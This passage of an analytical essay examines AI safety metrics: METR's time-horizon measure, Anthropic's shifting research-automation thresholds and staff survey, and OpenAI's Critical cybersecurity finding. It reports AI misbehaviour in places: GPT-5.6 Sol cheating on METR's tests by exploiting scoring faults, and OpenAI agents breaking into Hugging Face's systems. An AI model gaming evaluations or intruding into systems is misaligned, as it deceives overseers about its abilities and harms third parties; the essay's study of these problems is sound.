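The calculation makes the judgement explicit, but someone still has to choose *s*, just as someone had to choose *c* for the chatbot filters, and nobody has good data on how much harm one dangerous answer does. Multiplication can also make rare disasters look negligible. In an illustrative estimate, Yu and colleagues put a medium-sized platform's yearly liability on the order of $10,000, which would hardly worry a company. Such an estimate depends almost entirely on how it treats the rare severe cases. Yu and colleagues warn that companies could use severity scales for show, and they recommend adding safety margins, as engineers do, for failures that the tests didn't cover.

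It is also unclear who could do the calculation. Developers know roughly how often people ask their chatbots for each kind of harmful help, but they have privacy and commercial reasons not to publish those figures. Outside researchers can write prompts and run the models, but without the figures they can only count violations or guess at the risk.

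## METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what models can do, whereas refusal rates and attack success rates describe what they will do. Its best-known metric, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. AI companies, forecasters and investors soon followed it closely, although METR's staff kept warning that individual values were imprecise.

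### How METR calculates it

The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, took between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven were machine learning research problems of eight hours each.
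2. Time people doing them. METR used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.
3. Run each model about eight times on each task. A program scores the result, and METR converts the score into success or failure.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.

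The curve is logistic, which means it falls in an S-shape from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. The other two numbers, *h* and β, come from the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is 0 and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by *e*^β.

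METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. In the original paper, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days.

### What the 50% bar does

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, using the original suite. These two values are enough to recover the slope. At an 80% success rate the odds of success are 4 to 1, so:

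β = ln 4 / log₂(289/27) = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.41

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.5. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate:

| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min |
| 90% | 7 min |
| 95% | 2 min |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Kwa and colleagues say their dataset was too small to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates such as 95%.

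Opus 4.5 had an unusually flat curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the models in the original paper, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. A model with a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of three hours would have an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, so it would rank below Opus 4.5 at 50% but above it at 80%.

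METR took the 50% threshold from item response theory, a method in educational testing that defines a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of answering correctly. The threshold is also practical, because near 50% every model has a mix of successes and failures to fit the curve to. With a threshold near 99%, one task in a hundred with confusing instructions could determine the result. Kwa and colleagues found that the choice had little effect on the trend, since the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 50% horizon.

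### Why task length

Kwa and colleagues wanted a scale that could compare models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No single benchmark could do this, because one that GPT-2 could attempt would be trivial for later models. They also objected that benchmark designers often select tasks because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with people. The time people take to complete a task can be measured for easy and hard tasks alike, and readers already have a feel for it, much the same as Pearson had said about a correlation of 0.6.

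Researchers were considering task length before METR created its metric. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI used an "effective horizon length" for the tasks a model would have to learn. In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed rating AI systems by how much time human experts would need to match them. He expected that if a system could outperform most experts who were given a month, it could also found companies and make scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues cite both and use Ngo's month (167 working hours) as the target for their extrapolation.

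METR also had a particular danger in mind. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the suite's tasks as indicative of those that could help AI agents assist in AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks fully automated AI research is the most likely route to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors. Several developers' safety policies have thresholds for the same ability. Research projects take weeks or months, so anyone worried about this would naturally ask how long a task a model can manage. This is a prior commitment like Pearson's, but it is better documented because the people involved wrote it down before the metric existed.

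When METR extended the method to other fields in 2025, it excluded benchmarks where more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, because human time predicted success on them too weakly for a time horizon to be meaningful.

### How the number spread

METR published its results on 19 March 2025. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, and METR soon added them to the chart. In a letter that year, the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang wrote that many people first encountered the idea that AI will matter a great deal through the metric. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes him and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called the metric the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

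By 2026 forecasters were using time horizons to state their predictions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, who has since joined METR, recalls that she had expected the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. She began to reconsider when METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to estimate when the horizon will reach a working week, month and year. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used the same kind of measure for cybersecurity tasks, and METR now runs its tests on the institute's software.

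The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for longer time horizons, and that some people half-jokingly credit the chart with holding up the global stock market. OpenAI also began to sort its agents' work in its reports by how long it would take a human. Investors and developers may follow a metric for different reasons than the researchers who designed it.

Much of the explanation is that the time horizon was a single number with a trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models were getting nearly full marks on new benchmarks almost as soon as the benchmarks appeared. Each replacement had a new scale, so nobody could combine the scores into one trend. METR's chart covered six years on one axis, and its straight line encouraged people to extrapolate.

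METR was also independent of the developers, and it had few competitors because repeating its work requires hundreds of hours of expert labour and access to the latest models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so it isn't an independent measurement. Comparability would then have kept people using the metric, as in the model of BLEU's survival, because a forecaster who used a different unit would have had to convert it for everyone else. But the sequence of events is also consistent with the epistemic account, in which the time horizon was simply the best long-run measure available in 2025.

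Some of the time horizon's popularity came from the mistaken belief that it measures how long an AI can work independently. METR's note on the metric's limitations (January 2026), by one of the paper's main authors, says that it does not. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes, or work on it all night and fail.

### Cheating and other scoring decisions

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release. According to R&D World, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. Cheating here means getting credit without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR had to decide how to treat those attempts, and METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) depended heavily on that decision.

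| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every seven months, that difference would represent more than two and a half years of progress. METR did not call any of the three a robust measurement.

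The standard rule of counting cheating attempts as failures is defensible, because a user who wants working software gets nothing from a program that only passes the test by cheating. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the rule can understate its ability. Discarding the attempts also affects the result, because it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The right rule depends on whether the metric is supposed to measure useful work or the limit of what a model could do, which METR's definition doesn't specify. To judge the model's capabilities, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which made its assessment less independent than usual.

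Less visible decisions also affect the result. METR's post on modelling assumptions (March 2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following sparse data too closely. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. This is small compared with the effect of cheating, but the post says that results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models solved more of the suite.

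### Too few long tasks

A horizon estimate is most precise when the suite contains many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

On Opus 4.5's curve, going from 50% to 60% success multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, which corresponds to one doubling of task length. So a model that solves 60% of tasks at a given length has about twice the horizon of one that solves 50%. With 14 tasks, that is a difference of one or two tasks. METR fits the curve to the whole suite, so one extra success doesn't double the horizon, but small differences in performance can produce large differences in the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could improve its score by training on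 similar problems, even by accident.

One of the paper's authors answered a similar criticism in a discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The author conceded that a time horizon uses data inefficiently, and said that METR had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are hard to produce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

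The expanded suite wasn't enough for long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's progress report for February 2026 called the suite nearly saturated. METR also treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, so *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves models with such values out of its trend. This is sensible, but the forecasts therefore omit the newest and strongest models.

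### What human time leaves out

Witkin, whom The Indian Express calls an AI researcher, argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He considers the tasks artificial and says the people METR timed were a very small, biased sample drawn from its staff's peers. Kwa and colleagues had already disclosed most of the problems with the tasks. A program scores every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize a single mistake.

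METR's researchers reply that these features affect how well models perform more than how fast they improve. They rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The reply is reasonable, but even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison can't establish how fast models improve at work that only a person can judge.

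A similar defence applies to the sample of people. If everyone METR timed were twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the bias varied with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in November and reached a similar conclusion. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. The data couldn't rule out the troubling possibility of bias from METR giving the harder tasks to better professionals.

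In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's problems but calls measuring their difficulty by how long experts take a flawed premise. Some things that people do in seconds, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, and some that take people days are easy for it. Within METR's suite, human time tracks difficulty fairly well, explaining about 83% of the variation in average success rates. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

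How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from METR's own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. In one case, a contractor needed 81 minutes to fix what a maintainer fixed in 5. The models' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon may therefore correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of work by an employee who knows the project.

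### Reliability and real work

In May 2026, after METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 16 hours, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objected that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar. It argued that generative AI's main weakness is unreliability, which a chart of 50% success doesn't address at all. METR does publish 80% horizons, but Marcus is right that it has no data for 95% or 99%.

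How much this matters depends on the use. An airline couldn't use software that works half the time. A laboratory that can easily check results might let an agent try ten times and keep the attempt that worked, and so might an attacker. METR is concerned with automated research and dangerous capabilities, so a 50% success threshold is easier to defend for its purposes than for a company deciding whether to replace its accountants with an agent.

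Later in the year, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provided data from real work. It estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help, with the tasks split into two groups by the hours a person would need. The formula for METR's curve gives rough horizons if each group is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 for the other.

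| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% values are weak evidence because they are extrapolated far below two hours, but they agree with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technologist Ramez Naam. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and he concludes that such charts badly overstate what AI can do at work.

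The gap in level is less of a problem for METR than it appears, because OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know its code, whereas METR's times come from people new to the task. Multiplying 2.2 hours by the 5-to-18-fold difference that METR found gives 11 to 40 hours, which is close to METR's values for the best models of 2026. That difference came from a handful of problems, so the agreement could be a coincidence. The slow growth at 80% is harder to reconcile with METR's results. The original paper found nearly equal growth at both success rates, but OpenAI's figures suggest that this may not hold for real research.

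METR responded to some of these problems on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concede in the second half of their title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's employees considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

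### An evaluator's interests

METR has no model to sell, so it lacks the commercial motive that Northpointe had in the COMPAS dispute, but it still has interests. The Indian Express reports that METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, that AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work on safety at OpenAI. METR could benefit from an alarming chart because it was founded to warn about dangerous AI, but it also depends on AI companies for early access to their models and might want to avoid offending them.

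METR's record doesn't fit a simple preference for alarming results. In 2025 it published a randomised trial in which experienced developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. AI sceptics welcomed this finding, though a 2026 follow-up estimated a speedup of about 20%. METR's standard rule gave the lowest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its March 2026 correction lowered its headline numbers. It is harder to test whether METR defers to companies, because it is unclear what results they would want. A long horizon helps advertise a model but might also bring stricter precautions.

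Another study better documents METR's dependence on access. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR disclosed this and acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main measure in the study was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, rather than the time horizon. If METR cared mainly about promoting its own metric, it would probably have used the time horizon there.

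METR's concerns explain part of the choice, since people with other concerns would have designed the metric differently. An economist studying jobs would have sampled tasks by how many people do them, and included far more than software and research. An insurer would have required 99% reliability. METR's concern with autonomous AI research explains why it chose these tasks and measured their length. It doesn't explain the 50% bar, which METR chose for a statistical reason, or the metric's popularity among investors, most of whom have no particular interest in METR's mission.

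## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It sets capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger precautions. Measurements are therefore supposed to lead to action under a framework, whereas nobody has to act when METR publishes a longer time horizon. Usually the same developer writes the threshold, chooses the test, runs it, interprets the result and pays for the precautions, so if interests shape any AI safety metrics, they should shape these.

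### From a threshold to a precaution

A framework links a threshold stated in words to a test, a judgement and a precaution. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. As an early test, Anthropic checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then judged whether the model was far enough below the threshold. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. It also had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

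The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it had not. Testers also had to use versions of the model without safety training, because refusals could hide what the model could do.

The software tasks could show that a model was below the threshold, but not that it had reached it. An AI that could replace a researcher could surely do a day's programming, so a model that failed the tasks could not replace one. A model that passed might still be unable to choose a research question or notice a flawed experiment, so the tasks lost most of their value once models began to pass.

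### How the wording changed

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research several times. The table is based on the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the texts of the policy.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The model can replicate itself and adapt without human help (no threshold for AI research yet) |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The model can significantly advance AI development |
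| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: replacing an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As before, but a doubling of researchers' productivity does not count as a doubling of progress |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As before, but a constant or slowing pace of progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

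The October 2024 revision gave Anthropic more freedom to choose the test. The first policy had relied on evaluations that Anthropic specified in advance, while Version 2.0 required a written argument that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or exaggerate a model's danger, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic also dropped a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the threshold, because the science of evaluation couldn't support such precise predictions.

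These are good reasons, and Anthropic published them alongside some of its own lapses. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy's web page that it replaced the autonomy tasks named in the first policy without amending it. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The second lapse is more worrying, because weak testing makes a model look safer than it is.

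Version 2.1 split the threshold into two levels and quantified the higher one. A model would reach it if one year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic measured progress by effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold from hardware, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after the initial training. Two years' progress in one would therefore be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. But the 3-fold figure was an informal estimate. If it had been 2-fold, an average year would have been about 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold.

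The early test was vague in a different way, because Anthropic didn't state how often a model had to succeed at the two-to-eight-hour tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of almost five hours at a 50% success rate, which is within that range, but only 27 minutes at 80%, which is far below it.

### A survey of 16 employees

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were too easy for its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

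The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, although a 45% chance is too high to rule out that the model met the threshold. Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's capabilities on reflection.

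METR objected that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Its introduction described it as a main input for deciding whether the model required the next level of safeguards, and the table with the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%.

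In its summary of the review, METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. METR's assessment supports Anthropic's conclusion but not its method, because a developer must assess the risk before release and cannot wait for evidence from months of public use.

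METR's independence was also limited. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it didn't use it and redacted nothing.

### Doubling the pace of progress

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced that threshold. Business Today (2026) quotes the new wording, which refers to AI that can automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of leading researchers.

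Under version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold in two ways. It could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Alternatively, AI capabilities as a whole could improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. For this second route, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

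Suppose an index of capabilities rose by 10 points a year before AI helped with research. If it now rises by 20 points a year and automation is the likely cause, a model may have crossed Anthropic's threshold. But suppose it rises by 12 points and would have risen by only 5 without AI, because the easy improvements have run out. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, even though AI has multiplied the pace by 2.4. It argues that whatever is slowing progress could continue to offset the help from AI. This is reasonable if the danger is that capabilities grow too fast for society to respond. Someone more worried about how much a company relies on AI for its own development would want to measure the gap between the 12-point rise and the 5 points expected without AI.

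Anthropic wrote in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty is delay, since establishing a trend takes several models. Anthropic tries to deal with this in its policy by including a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed. METR suggested tracking earlier signs, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

The requirement that automation cause the speedup may be the most important part of the threshold. The doubling of pace that METR found in Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 is close to the number in the threshold, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed it, because more hardware or staff could also have caused the doubling.

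### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a more direct measure of how much research its models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using Slack messages and other internal records, and found that Claude led 26% of it in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

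Anthropic acknowledged that its own models assigned the ratings. A model might overrate AI's work, but a constant bias would not explain the rise. If the same judge rated both months, the low February figure implies that the judge rarely mistook other work for AL4 that month. The rise could still be partly an error if AL3 work, probably the easiest to confuse with AL4, had become much more common by August. Having people rate a sample from each month would show how large the error is.

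The index also can't reveal whether progress has doubled. Suppose research consists of tasks that people used to do one after another, and the index shows each level's share of the time these took. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. But AL3 work presumably becomes faster too. If AL4 work (26%) is ten times as fast as before, AL3 work (64%) twice as fast and the remaining 10% unchanged, the speedup is:

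1 / (0.26/10 + 0.64/2 + 0.10) = 1 / 0.446 = 2.2

So the same index value could correspond to a speedup well below 2 or slightly above it. Even the larger figure applies only to researchers' labour, and Anthropic points out that doubling an input doesn't necessarily double progress. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Staff estimates have a similar problem. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median respondent thought the model Mythos Preview roughly quadrupled their output. But output is not the same as progress, and in METR's earlier randomised trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

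### Did the changes suit Anthropic?

The timing of Anthropic's changes makes self-interest seem a plausible explanation, since each change made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic replaced the entry-level threshold just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. In April, shortly after its staff had estimated that their output had quadrupled, it clarified that productivity didn't count. The July revision excluded another way of crossing the threshold.

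The first two are weaker evidence than they seem. Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required little new from Anthropic, which already met the required security standard and had promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. As for productivity, version 2.2 had defined the doubling by progress in 2025, long before the poll. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, and the older text supports this.

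Version 3.0 made a more important change to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Under version 2.2, crossing the threshold for dramatic acceleration required at least security against state-backed attackers. Version 3.4 lists roughly that standard of security among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be correct, but a company that simply didn't want to pause could give the same reason. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on, and describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle.

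Weaker consequences could lead developers to measure more honestly, because they would have less reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed the threshold. Crossing it would still have some consequences. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would have to delay development until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also have to get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions.

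Anthropic's interests therefore explain the weaker commitments better than they explain the choice of metric. A group with similar concerns and no product to sell might still have set a lower threshold. METR criticised Anthropic for focusing on full automation, because AI that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction could already speed up progress enormously. In version 3.4, Anthropic partly addresses this criticism by counting acceleration, and accepts that adding lower or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

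### OpenAI's costly finding

OpenAI's decisions about cybersecurity are harder to explain by self-interest. The 2025 version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical level could create new routes, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical models.

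In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

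If self-interest alone determined how companies apply thresholds, a company would keep finding its best models just below any threshold that would delay them. OpenAI did the opposite, at some disadvantage to itself. Its defenders can fairly cite this as evidence that the evaluation influenced the decision.

Advertising may explain why OpenAI announced the Critical finding prominently, since the label implies that Astra is better at hacking than any other model on the market. But OpenAI could have advertised that ability with benchmark scores alone, so advertising doesn't explain why it also paused work and restricted access, unless those precautions were much less burdensome than they appeared.

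A better reply is that OpenAI needed to regain trust. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after it discovered the attack. Few people would then have believed that its next model posed little cyber risk, so denying the risk could have harmed OpenAI too. This would be an example of outside pressure, though it changed how OpenAI applied its threshold rather than giving it a new metric.

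The Astra case doesn't show whether the announcement reflected a sincere judgement or an attempt to restore trust, because either would have led to it. It would be more informative if a developer reported a finding that hurt its own interests when outsiders had no other way to discover the danger.

### When the applicant chooses the test

A comparison with drug approval suggests how a developer's control of the test can affect the result. In Tetenov's model, companies are deterred from seeking approval for useless drugs because the regulator sets the standard and every trial is expensive. Under a safety framework, the developer sets the standard, an additional test costs little compared with the revenue from a new AI model, and the developer wants a negative result.

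Suppose a test has an 80% chance of revealing a dangerous ability that a model has, and a 5% chance of a false alarm on a harmless model. The table compares three rules, assuming the tests' errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous model appears safe | Harmless model causes an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One test, fixed in advance | 20% | 5% |
| Five tests, the developer relies on the most reassuring | 67% | almost 0% |
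| Five tests, any alarm counts | 0.03% | 23% |

The tests are equally good in every row. In the second row, the developer can make a dangerous model look safe two times out of three without falsifying anything. In the third, safety comes with frequent false alarms, which a developer would understandably want to investigate. Anthropic did this when it followed up with five employees, but it questioned only those whose answers suggested danger, so it could not find any employees who had given a reassuring answer by mistake.

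The cost of testing won't deter a developer from submitting a dangerous model to an evaluation. If the evaluation costs $1 million and releasing the model without extra precautions is worth $500 million, Tetenov's formula implies that a developer that cared only about money would test a dangerous model unless the chance of the test wrongly clearing it was below 0.2%, and tests of AI capabilities are nowhere near that reliable.

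The comparison is unfair to developers in some ways. The company in Tetenov's model knows that its drug is useless, while a developer may not know what its model can do. Developers would also suffer from a catastrophe that their own model caused. There is no evidence that Anthropic ran several tests on Opus 4.6 and picked the most reassuring. It turned to a survey because most of its tests had become too easy for the model, and METR reached the same conclusion from other evidence.

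AI developers can't simply register their tests in advance, as drug companies do, because a test chosen a year ahead may be too easy by the time the model is ready. A compromise would be to let developers add tests at any time but require them to report the results of every test they had announced. Readers could then see when a test had become too easy and what replaced it.

### What outsiders ask for

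Governments and researchers have begun to demand more outside scrutiny, but they mostly let developers choose the metric. For example, developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, test their models with state-of-the-art methods, and report to the EU's AI Office. They usually have to bring in independent evaluators too. The code specifies kinds of risk that they must cover, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe tests.

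The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Outsiders can estimate the number of operations fairly easily, and a developer can't argue about what it means. But it measures the computing power used in training rather than what the model can do, so its construct validity falls as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power.

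An audit law such as Illinois's requires outside scrutiny, but its effect depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would have to accept a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" if the framework allowed it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to be able to define metrics themselves instead of validating the company's choices. They compare the present system to companies "checking their own homework".

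Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain work and influence from the proposal. This is a reason to look closely at who would pay the auditors. The paper calls for disclosure of financial ties and for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

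The White House accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which is a metric. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

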